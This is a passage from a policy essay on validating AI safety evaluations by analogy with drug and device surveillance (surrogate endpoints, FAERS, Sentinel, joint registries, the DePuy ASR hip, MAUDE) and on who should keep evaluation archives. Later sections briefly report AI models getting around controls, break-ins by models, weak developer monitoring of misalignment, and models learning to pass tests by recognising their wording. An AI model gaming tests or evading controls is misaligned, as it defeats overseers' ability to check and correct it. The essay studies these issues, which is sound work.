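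Early signs are good. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory studies under way or complete. But this is a single year, and an early start doesn't guarantee that a trial will finish on time or measure the right thing.

AI developers could adopt the timing without any new law. On the day of a release, a developer could publish the outcome it will measure, its reporting deadline, and the person responsible, and then post short progress reports. This takes little work compared with the evaluation. But developers can't voluntarily copy the threat of losing the approval. Edward Cliff, the senior researcher on the JAMA study, warns that even the FDA gives up much of its leverage once it grants regular approval. An AI developer that releases a model without conditions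 is in that position from the start.

### When a surrogate deserves trust

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s it seemed reasonable to give them drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts how the CAST trial tested this with 1,498 such patients. Half received one of two of these drugs, and half received a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

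Statisticians therefore distinguish two relationships. The patient-level relationship is how well a patient's result on the surrogate predicts that patient's outcome. The trial-level relationship is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that a single trial is enough to estimate the patient-level relationship, but the trial-level relationship requires several trials.

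Patients whose tumours disappear can be more likely to survive than other patients, even when a treatment that makes more tumours disappear doesn't improve survival overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old treatment makes the tumour disappear in 30 of 100 patients. After five years, 27 of those 30 (90%) and 42 of the other 70 (60%) are alive, a total of 69. A new treatment makes the tumour disappear in 50 of 100 patients, but the extra 20 are no more likely to survive than before, so 12 of them do. There are then 27 + 12 = 39 survivors among the 50 whose tumours disappeared (78%) and 30 among the other 50 (60%), which is still a total of 69.

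Something similar seems to happen in breast cancer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis of 12 trials in which 11,955 patients received drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery did much better afterwards. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the rate of disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later relapse and survival (95% interval 0 to 25%). In eight trials of a different kind of treatment, given after surgery, the effect on the time patients lived without the disease explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival (67 to 100%). *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* found no trial-level correlation between tumour disappearance and survival.

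Later treatment can also weaken the link between the surrogate and survival. *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* notes that doctors can now give further drugs to patients whose tumours remain after surgery. These patients live longer, but their result on the surrogate stays the same. Similarly, adding a filter to a risky AI model after testing improves the outcome without changing the test score.

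Bodies that decide whether health services should pay for a drug commonly rank evidence for a surrogate endpoint at three levels, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. From weakest to strongest, these are a plausible biological mechanism, a patient-level correlation, and a trial-level relationship. For AI evaluations, the argument that test tasks resemble dangerous real tasks is evidence at the weakest level. A correlation across models between test scores and incidents is closer to the middle level.

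### The equivalent data for an AI test

A correlation across models may be enough to tell which of several models is riskier, but not whether retraining a model until it refuses more of the test's harmful requests has made users safer. The model may only have learned to recognise requests worded like those in the test.

To find out, evaluators need to pair changes in the test result with changes in the outcome. For each update to a model, let s be the logarithm of the new failure rate on the test divided by the old one, and let t be the same quantity for failures in real use. With enough updates, an analyst can fit

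t = a + b × s

If a is 0 and b is 1, halving failures on the test goes with halving them in use, but if b is 0.5, it goes with only a 29% reduction in use. The scatter around the line shows how far any single update may depart from it. An analyst can also work out how much an update must improve on the test before it is likely to improve in use, which would help someone decide whether to approve it.

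The cleanest data would come from running the old and new versions at the same time on randomly assigned users, with the same safeguards and graders. Large developers probably make many such comparisons already for commercial reasons. The closest published evidence is OpenAI's deployment simulation, but it covered only a few releases, and those models were deployed one after another instead of side by side.

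Large comparisons can be faster to run in AI than in medicine. The eight breast cancer trials with the strong result included 21,480 patients and must have taken many years, whereas the developers of a popular chatbot could run eight large comparisons in a few months. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, advise researchers to collect the outcome that matters even when their trial is too small to reach a conclusion about it, because others can pool the results. That advice suits AI evaluators, since few will see enough serious failures in one comparison to reach a conclusion.

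A relationship found for one kind of change may not hold for another. Refusal training and output filters work differently, so the relationship probably needs to be estimated separately for each. The review of flecainide, one of the two drugs in CAST, describes a similar error in medicine, where doctors applied a result about heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

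### Registering trials so that failures stay visible

If 20 companies each test a worthless drug at the usual statistical threshold, on average one of them will get a positive result. Anyone who sees only that result will think the drug works. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers list each trial and its main outcome in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. US law requires the results of many trials to appear there within a year of completion.

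The Makena case shows how a trial register can help regulators find other evidence on a drug. The FDA's drug centre searched ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical literature and found three placebo-controlled trials of the hormone in women at high risk for other reasons, such as carrying twins or triplets. None showed a significant effect. Liu and colleagues also used the register to trace confirmatory trials, as did Naci and colleagues.

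However, many trials do not report their results on time, as the law requires. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Because the trials were registered, the researchers could count the missing results and name the organisations responsible. Outsiders can't do this for AI evaluations because they don't know which tests a developer ran.

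Registration would be easier to evade in AI. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so a company can't easily run one in secret and register it afterwards. An evaluator can run a benchmark in an afternoon, see the score and then register the test as if it hadn't been run. Registration is therefore more convincing for tests that an independent organisation runs, and for predictions about what will happen after release, because those outcomes don't exist yet.

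### FAERS and reports without a denominator

FAERS, the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System, collects reports of harm that people suspect a drug caused. Patients, doctors and pharmacists can choose whether to report, but drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from FAERS alone, because many harms go unreported, some are reported twice, and the database doesn't record how many people took the drug.

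Analysts look instead for events that turn up unusually often among a drug's reports. A common measure is the share of one drug's reports that mention an event, divided by the same share for all other drugs. In a made-up example, 30 of 600 reports on a drug mention liver failure (5%), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports on other drugs (1%). The ratio is 5, which is a good reason to investigate. If news coverage then prompts another 600 people to report nausea from the drug, the ratio for liver failure falls to 2.5, even though the risk of liver failure hasn't changed.

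A public channel like this would be useful for AI, mainly for discovering harms that no test was designed to detect. Stein and colleagues, who use the FDA's monitoring as one of their models for AI, point out that incident reporting in healthcare works best when reports lead to standard corrective actions.

Several parts of this approach would transfer poorly to AI. A patient can read a drug's name and dose on the packet, but someone using an AI product may not know which model or version produced an answer. Doctors can recognise liver failure, while many harms from AI have no agreed definition. The ratio also only measures how a product differs from the rest, so if every chatbot encouraged the same delusion equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1.

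### Sentinel and questions sent to the data

Sentinel, another FDA system, provides data on how many people took a drug, which FAERS lacks. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their own patient records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends each organisation the same program, which might count the people who started a drug and how many of them went to hospital with bleeding within 90 days. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and generally returns summary figures, so the FDA can combine the results without collecting the medical records centrally.

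The two systems gave different impressions of dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. FAERS soon received many reports of serious bleeding. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older standard drug, and found that bleeding rates were not higher with dabigatran. Doctors may have reported bleeding more readily because the drug was new. But a larger FDA study of older patients later found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, along with fewer strokes and deaths. Even when researchers know how many patients took each drug, they still need to compare similar patients.

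This design could address the objection that AI conversations are too private or commercially valuable to share. An evaluator could send the same counting program and grader to several companies and receive only the numbers of conversations and failures. The companies would first need a shared format for usage records.

A harder problem is that AI developers often hold the records of their own products, whereas Sentinel's partners mostly didn't make the drugs they report on. Someone would need to check that a developer ran the program unaltered on all the relevant conversations. Stein and colleagues warn that promises of full confidentiality in other industries' monitoring have led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Unlike health insurers, which receive hospital bills, most chatbot companies also don't learn what happens to people afterward.

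### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's molecule doesn't change, so evidence from 2011 still applies to a pill made in 2023. The FDA's draft guidance puts the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit in cancer at about three years. AI models are replaced faster than that. OpenAI deployed GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, so few people would still be using GPT-5 by the end of a three-year confirmatory study.

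Developers also change a model's instructions and safeguards while it is on the market, and customers change it further. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) counts pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety, among the existing systems that AI governance can learn from, but argues that rules targeting the trained model are incomplete because people can add capability afterwards through scaffolds or by letting the model make many attempts. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) challenge the comparison more directly. They argue that simply applying FDA-style approval would suit the most advanced AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties share in building and using a system. They think better evaluation methods could overcome some of these problems.

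Accelerated approval also mainly involves uncertainty about a drug's benefit, while the most urgent AI evaluations are about harm. Drug trials before approval often miss rare harms. The draft guidance acknowledges that accelerated approvals tend to rest on smaller or shorter trials, which reveal less about rare or delayed side effects. A dangerous-capability test that finds nothing resembles a small safety study more than it resembles Makena's first trial. The closest medical parallel to checking that result is gradually collecting reports and patient records after approval.

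Withdrawal also works differently for drugs and AI models. The FDA could stop the sale of Makena and its generics on a single day. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights the public has already downloaded. A confirmatory study of a downloaded model can still improve later decisions, but it can't reverse the release.

Models are replaced too quickly for a slow trial of each one, but researchers can still validate a test across many updates. A developer could keep an unchanged copy of a released model running for a small random share of users and measure outcomes over weeks. That would be long enough to measure common failures, but researchers would have to pool data from many versions to measure rare ones.

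## How device regulators and registries follow products in use

Medical devices, from artificial hips to software that reads scans, resemble AI models more closely than drugs do. Manufacturers revise devices while they are on sale, and their results depend partly on the skill of the surgeon or technician. Many devices also reach patients with little clinical evidence. In the United States, nearly all AI-enabled devices have been cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route doesn't require prospective testing on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes.

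Gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of such clearances, because the older device in each comparison may have had little testing. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this criticism of medical AI, and it also applies to a developer who judges each new model mainly against the previous one. If testers underestimated the danger of the first model, finding that the fifth is no more dangerous than the fourth isn't very reassuring.

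Regulators therefore depend heavily on what they learn after a device goes on sale. Their sources include databases of reported problems and registries that enrol every patient who receives a product.

### How a joint registry finds a bad implant

When an artificial hip fails, a surgeon usually has to remove or replace part of it in a second operation, called a revision. A national joint registry receives a record of each operation, including the exact product. If the patient later has a revision, even at another hospital, the registry links the new record to the old one. It can then calculate a failure rate from the number of failures, the number of implants and the time they have been in use.

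This works because a product failure usually leads to a revision operation, which the registry records even if nobody suspects the product or files a complaint.

Australia's registry began collecting data in 1999 and became fully national for hips and knees in 2002. Participation is voluntary, but every hospital and surgeon takes part, according to Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* The registry measures exposure in component-years (one implant in one patient for one year). According to *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*, a study of knee implants, the registry identifies a product as an outlier when its revision rate is more than twice that of comparable products and the excess is statistically significant at the 5% level. The registry for England and Wales has a similar rule.

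Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparable hips have 0.8 revisions per 100 component-years. If 500 patients have had a new hip for an average of two years, the registry would expect 8 revisions in 1,000 component-years. If it records 20, the rate is 2.5 times the group's, and chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 4,000 times. With 50 patients, two revisions would also give a rate 2.5 times the group's, but chance would produce two or more about 19% of the time, so the registry couldn't yet identify the hip as an outlier.

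### The DePuy ASR hip

In 2003, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the ASR hip, which had a metal ball moving in a metal socket. One version, the resurfacing hip, preserved more of the patient's thigh bone than the other, the ASR XL, which was a conventional total replacement. Both entered the European market as substantially equivalent to existing implants, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014). Australia's regulator told the country's parliament that it normally considers European assessments before a device goes on sale in Australia.

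The Australian registry was the first registry to report a high revision rate for the ASR hip implant, in 2007. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* quotes the registry's later finding that 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed a revision within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips. De Steiger, Hang and colleagues analysed the registry's data and found that the ASR XL also did worse than other conventional metal-on-metal hips.

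In the 2009 report of the registry for England and Wales, the ASR resurfacing hip had a revision rate of 7.5% at three years. The British benchmark was 10% at ten years, commonly read as 1% a year, so the ASR's rate was about two and a half times what the benchmark allowed.

DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia at the end of 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010, about three years after the first Australian warning. By then about 93,000 patients had received the implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

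Some of the delay was statistical. Members of the English and Welsh registry's steering committee wrote that the registry could not confidently identify a problem until it had analysed the 2008 data. But after publishing the 7.5% figure in 2009, the registry did not report the implant to the British regulator until April 2010. The regulator issued an alert that month about metal-on-metal hips in general. Wienroth and colleagues argue that the regulator could have called for a halt to ASR operations based on the 2009 report.

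DePuy first responded by advising surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. A revision rate can't fully settle whether the implant or the surgeon is at fault, because an implant may fail through bad design, bad surgery, or a design that leaves surgeons little room for error. From 2008 onwards, researchers published the explanation that the design caused heavy wear, but DePuy has never accepted that the hip was defective. Whichever explanation was right, patients were better off with a rival product. An AI developer might likewise blame failures on customers' prompts or scaffolds, and a registry could at least show whether customers had fewer failures with other models.

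According to reports also cited by Wienroth and colleagues, studies that DePuy commissioned between 2005 and 2011 had warned of engineering flaws. The registries recorded what happened to patients but had no link to those studies. If patient records had been linked to engineering studies for many implants, researchers could have checked which engineering tests predict failure in patients.

Revisions are an imperfect criterion. A patient who lives with the pain and never has another operation counts as a success. After a recall, doctors examine patients more closely and may operate on some they would otherwise have left alone, so later revision rates partly reflect the recall.

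Even so, registries seem to be good value. Okafor and colleagues estimate that the Australian registry cost A$42 million between 1999 and 2022 and produced benefits worth A$434 million. Most of the benefit came from avoided revisions, which they estimated using a statistical model of what would have happened without a registry. One of the researchers works at the registry. But the benefits would exceed the costs even if they were only a fifth of the estimate.

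### Problem reports in MAUDE

The United States collects reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties, while patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

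Like FAERS, the FDA's database of suspected drug harms, MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each product, so its report counts can mislead. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. They may be unreliable or widely used, or their makers may be unusually conscientious about reporting. (The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its own table account for only 82%.)

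Some of the 275 reports about the glucose monitor describe user mistakes, including one case of expired test strips. A remote monitoring system for hospital patients has only two reports, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again. Ranking the products by number of reports would put the glucose monitor far above the patient-monitoring system.

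Categories such as death and injury are also little help in judging whether a device was at fault. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, and in each report the family either said the death was unrelated to the monitor or gave no sign that the monitor was involved. In another case, software that analyses blood flow in the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease. The maker reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

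None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Without a date, an analyst can't work out which version of the software was running.

Problems that nobody reports are harder to study. If doctors find a tool useless and stop looking at its output, they have no particular reason to report a malfunction.

### Identifiers and follow-up duties

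Regulators and registries need a reliable name for a product to link failures to it. The United States and the European Union require most devices to carry a unique device identifier. This code has one part for the model and another for details such as the batch, serial number or software version.

Software is difficult to track as a single product, because almost any update could count as a new one. The EU's medical device regulation requires a new model code when a change affects the software's performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, and it gives a new algorithm as an example. Bug fixes and security patches need only a new version code. Analysts can therefore pool data across minor updates, but someone has to decide which updates are minor, and a small change to an AI model's instructions can greatly alter its behaviour.

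Where no registry exists, regulators can make manufacturers collect follow-up data. Section 522 of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a post-market study for some devices, including those whose failure would probably have serious consequences and those that stay in the body for more than a year. In May 2011, the agency ordered the makers of metal-on-metal total hips to run these studies. DePuy had withdrawn the ASR nine months earlier, so the order came too late to prevent the ASR operations, though it could help patients with similar implants.

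The EU requires manufacturers to have a plan for continuing to collect clinical data on a device in use, or to explain why the device doesn't need one. The plan may draw on a registry, a new study, published research or feedback from users. These sources vary greatly in quality, and user feedback has many of the same weaknesses as MAUDE reports.

The EU is also building a shared database, EUDAMED, with six modules. The four covering companies, devices and their identifiers, certificates, and market surveillance by national authorities became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Welcome to the EUDAMED information centre*. The other two, for clinical studies and incident reports, are still under development, as Austria's regulator, BASG, explains in *EUDAMED*, so the EU does not yet have a common record of device incidents. Manufacturers will probably have to keep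 using national systems for incident reports until the new module is ready, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

To work around this gap, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used software to collect manufacturers' safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries, then searched by company and device name. This produced 909 matches for AI-enabled devices. Removing notices about other matters, such as accessories, left 686, and removing duplicates left 179.

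### How well these systems catch failures of medical AI

Ren and colleagues studied 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half within 15 months of authorisation. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE and no European safety notice.

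The search may have missed some reports filed under other names. Even so, someone watching only these two sources would have had little chance of anticipating about half the recalls. The reports on the other half aren't clear evidence of early warning, because European notices announce corrective action and so may be part of the same event as the recall, and because the study appears to count reports from after a recall as well as before it.

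Usage problems, in which people didn't use the device as the manufacturer expected, were the most common type reported among the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. A test of the algorithm alone would miss such problems, much as a test of an AI model without its usual scaffold can miss failures that occur in a product.

The study is also relevant to whether evidence gathered before a device's release predicts later problems. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But the devices differed in other ways. For example, companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the standalone software. After adjustment for such differences, devices whose documents didn't make clear whether there had been a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one. The 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52,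 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

*PROACTIVE-AI* tries to forecast recalls from information available at clearance. The number of patients in a device's clinical trials had the most influence on its forecasts. An earlier analysis of the same dataset had linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation and to having a publicly traded manufacturer. *PROACTIVE-AI* treats the agreement on clinical evidence as a strength, but a flaw in the shared dataset could easily produce the same finding in both analyses.

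The finding about publicly traded manufacturers suggests a problem with using recalls as the criterion. A stock market listing doesn't make an algorithm less accurate, but listed companies may sell more devices, look harder for faults or announce recalls sooner. If so, a model that predicts recalls is partly predicting how much a device is used and how readily its faults are detected. Dividing recalls by the amount of use would help, but *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, found no overall estimate of harm from medical AI that included a denominator.

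For the same reason, a low number of reports is hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other devices cleared through 510(k). AI devices may be safer, perhaps because few go inside the body, but their failures may also be harder to notice than a broken implant.

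Babic and colleagues give an example of a failure that no single report could reveal. Software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it, so the software is badly calibrated. Yet a doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% prediction has no reason to report a problem, because one in five such patients would be healthy even if the predictions were accurate. Only someone with the predictions and diagnoses for the whole group can find the error.

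Performance can also change while the software stays the same. A tool developed with one group of patients may work less well on another, or the link between symptoms and disease may shift over time. Neither counts as a malfunction under the reporting rules. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers report every three months on any important changes to the training data or the conditions of use. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. They concede that a manufacturer may not know that its users have changed.

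The software often changes too. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received version updates. Quarterly reports would probably be frequent enough for these products, but some AI developers change a model's instructions or safeguards much more often. For them, attaching the version to each record of use would be better.

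### What an AI registry would have to record

A registry for AI could borrow the joint registries' basic method, with some changes:

| Part | Joint registry | AI registry |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The exact implant | The exact model, scaffold, instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Enrolment | Every joint replacement | Every deployment in a defined setting, with its amount of use |
| Failure | A revision | An event that the setting already records |
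| Earlier tests | Held elsewhere | A link to the evaluation's log and frozen prediction |

The product identifier could be a short code computed from all the components, so that changing any of them would produce a new code. But a developer who edited a model's instructions every week would then create 52 products a year, most with too little use to reveal a rare failure. The registry should therefore also store each component separately. Analysts could then pool all deployments of one model, or compare those with and without a particular filter, without deciding in advance which changes were minor.

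Hospitals and agencies often can't produce this code themselves, because they may not know when the company serving the model has changed it. The company would have to send the code with each response, or at least announce every change.

Organisations have to enrol when they start using a tool. If they joined only after something went wrong, the registry would become another incident database. It would also need to include abandoned deployments, since a tool that staff stopped using after a month may have failed without anyone complaining.

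The hardest choice is what to count as a failure. An AI error doesn't automatically lead to a recorded event like a second operation, so the registry needs a setting where errors tend to leave a record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several government agencies use AI assistants to draft decisions on benefit claims. On average, one draft in 10,000 leads to a decision that the agency later reverses because of an error by the assistant. One version of an assistant has 11 such reversals in 50,000 drafts, where the average rate would give 5. Chance would produce 11 or more only about 1.4% of the time, so that version would meet the Australian registry's two conditions.

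The ASR had been on sale for about four years when the Australian registry identified it, but a large agency might produce 50,000 drafts in a few weeks. Appeals can take months, however, and by then the agency may have replaced the assistant. Caseworkers' corrections would arrive sooner, but they are a surrogate for reversals on appeal, and a poor one if tired staff approve bad drafts without reading them. A registry for AI assistants could record both and check how well corrections predict reversals.

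A product can be an outlier because it handles harder cases. The agency with the worst results may give its assistant the hardest claims, just as some surgeons see the frailest patients. Comparing similar cases helps, and randomly assigning two versions to offices would help more. With dozens of versions to compare, a few would also differ significantly at the 5% level by chance, so the registry should treat an outlier as a reason to investigate.

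The link to the original test would make the registry a source of validation evidence. If an evaluator had predicted one reversal per 10,000 drafts for this version, the observed rate of 2.2 would count against the prediction. Researchers could then check the log to see whether most of the errors came from a kind of claim the test had left out. The registry would also have to record whether the tested and deployed systems had the same identifier, since the agency might have added its own documents or removed a filter after the test.

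### Where a registry could work

Hospitals are probably the best place to start, because they know which products they have bought, they keep records of what happens to patients, and many already contribute to medical registries. For software that looks for a disease in scans, the criterion could be a later diagnosis. This criterion is biased, because doctors order more follow-up tests for patients the software flags, and so find more of the disease in that group. To estimate how many cases the software misses, a hospital would need to follow up some of the patients it didn't flag.

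Government agencies are also promising. They can require product identifiers and usage figures in their contracts, and their decisions often produce records of corrections, complaints and appeals. Some of their work is secret and would have to stay out of a public registry. An agency that lets staff use a general assistant for any task would also have trouble defining a failure, so it makes sense to begin with a single task.

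General chat lacks most of what a registry needs, because developers seldom learn what happens to users afterwards. Checking users' medical or financial records would require their consent, and those who agreed might be quite different from those who refused. A study of volunteers could answer some questions about outcomes without enrolling everyone.

People can download and run open-weight models themselves, so nobody can list all the copies or tell how people have modified them. A hospital that runs such a model can still enrol its own deployment. The results would provide some evidence about the model in that hospital, with that scaffold and those safeguards, but very little about copies whose owners have removed the safeguards.

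A registry leaves out much of the use that worries evaluators most. People planning an attack won't enrol, and a registry of hospital software can't validate a test for help with biological weapons. It could validate tests for more ordinary failures, such as invented facts, misreported results and actions the user didn't authorise. These are common enough to count in a single setting, and evaluators already test for them before release.

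## Who keeps the archive, who may use it and who must contribute

Different organisations hold the material needed to check a pre-release test. An outside tester may have the logs, while the developer has the usage records and the only copy of the model. A hospital or agency may know what happened to the people affected. An archive has to connect these records without publishing users' conversations, instructions for making weapons or the answers to future tests.

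### What readers of a redacted report miss

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR, using the company's internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

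The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring and no way to correct it.

The number of incidents a developer records depends on how well it monitors for them, and this affects any validation that uses the count. Suppose a developer records 8 incidents. If its monitoring catches 80% of all incidents, about 10 occurred, but if it catches 20%, about 40 did. A test that predicted 10 would be about right in the first case and far too low in the second.

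The reviewers had only that one document to work from. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic also removed one incident from the public report entirely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's model Claude, commenting on the report, rated this incident among the most informative about alignment and suggested that an abstracted version could have been published. Abstracted versions seem a sensible default for an archive. A record could include the type of control a model got around and how staff noticed, but omit how to repeat it.

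Closer access doesn't remove the problem. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

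That may be a good reason in 2026 but a poor one in 2029, when competitors will probably know the same methods. An archive could keep the evidence sealed until an agreed date, after which researchers could check METR's judgement against both the evidence and what happened.

METR's disclosure terms have become clearer. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could leave without any announcement, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). An archive should adopt at least that rule, so that readers can tell a withheld record from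 one that never existed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that others could verify or falsify. If she is right, other researchers must be able to see how an evaluator reached its conclusion and dispute it, so letting one trusted evaluator read the secret records isn't enough.

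### Four possible keepers

| Keeper | Independence | Access to outcome data | Ability to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Poor, because it has a stake in the results | Very good for model behaviour, poor for what happens to users | Good, and it already holds most of the material |
| Government institute | Good with respect to developers, but exposed to changes of government | Potentially good if a law lets it demand data | Good, with established rules for sensitive information |
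| Research coalition | Fairly good, though members may work for developers | Poor | Poor for dangerous or personal material |
| Independent trust | Good if developers don't control its money or access | Depends on contracts | Uncertain, because it has to build its own security |

Any archive needs the developers, because only they can search all their own transcripts. But having to show records to an outsider can help a developer learn what they contain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models that way.

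Stein and colleagues think governments should lead, because independent researchers lack access and companies have little incentive to share. A government institute could also protect sensitive files better than a volunteer project. But its priorities can change after an election, and it may be reluctant to embarrass companies that voluntarily give it access to unreleased models.

*Every Eval Ever* is run by the coalition with the most experience of managing an open collection. Its contributors include university researchers and staff of companies such as IBM, Cisco and Meta. Anyone can inspect its records and rules, so it is suitable for public results but not for dangerous material, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent.

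METR is probably the closest thing to an independent trust, and its experience shows that one difficulty is security. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. An archive holding several developers' unpublished logs would be a more attractive target.

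The other difficulty is that a trust could refuse a company's money and still depend on it for access and permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

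These weaknesses are a reason to split the job. An independent body could keep a public index that lists each test, the decision it informed, the frozen prediction and the model version. The organisations that made the logs and usage records would keep them, under a duty to preserve them, and a government institute could inspect them. This arrangement puts fewer secrets in one place. But a company may fail, merge or lose files, so a second organisation should hold encrypted copies of the records behind the most important decisions.

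### Records that nobody can quietly change

An archive can't be trusted for checking predictions if someone can edit them after seeing the outcome. *Every Eval Ever* therefore treats a record as permanent once its maintainers accept it. A contributor corrects a small error, such as a mistyped identifier, by filing a new record. The old record stays, and the two link to each other. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers add a retraction flag and a brief reason but don't delete the record.

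When two records conflict, the maintainers can ask for more information or mark a record as disputed. They don't decide which of two methodologically valid runs is right. If they disagree about a change to the format, they record the majority's decision and the dissenting views. The correction procedure is still a proposal, because nobody had disputed a record when the project described it.

Keeping superseded records is particularly important for decision-driven evaluations. When the CORE-Bench team regraded Claude Opus 4.5, the new score became the better measure of the model. But anyone who had made a decision before the regrading had seen the old score, so a researcher studying that decision needs to know what it was.

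Under this procedure, adding a pointer or flag to an old record changes the file, so an outsider can't easily tell a permitted annotation from tampering. The archive could fix this small technical flaw by keeping annotations in a separate list and publishing a hash of each original file. Changing even one character of a file would change its hash.

Hashes also let a developer prove when it made a prediction without revealing the prediction at the time. The developer files the hash on the day of release and publishes the prediction later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches the one filed. If the prediction is short, such as "10 per 100,000", a rival could find it by hashing every plausible number. Adding a long random string to the prediction before hashing it prevents this.

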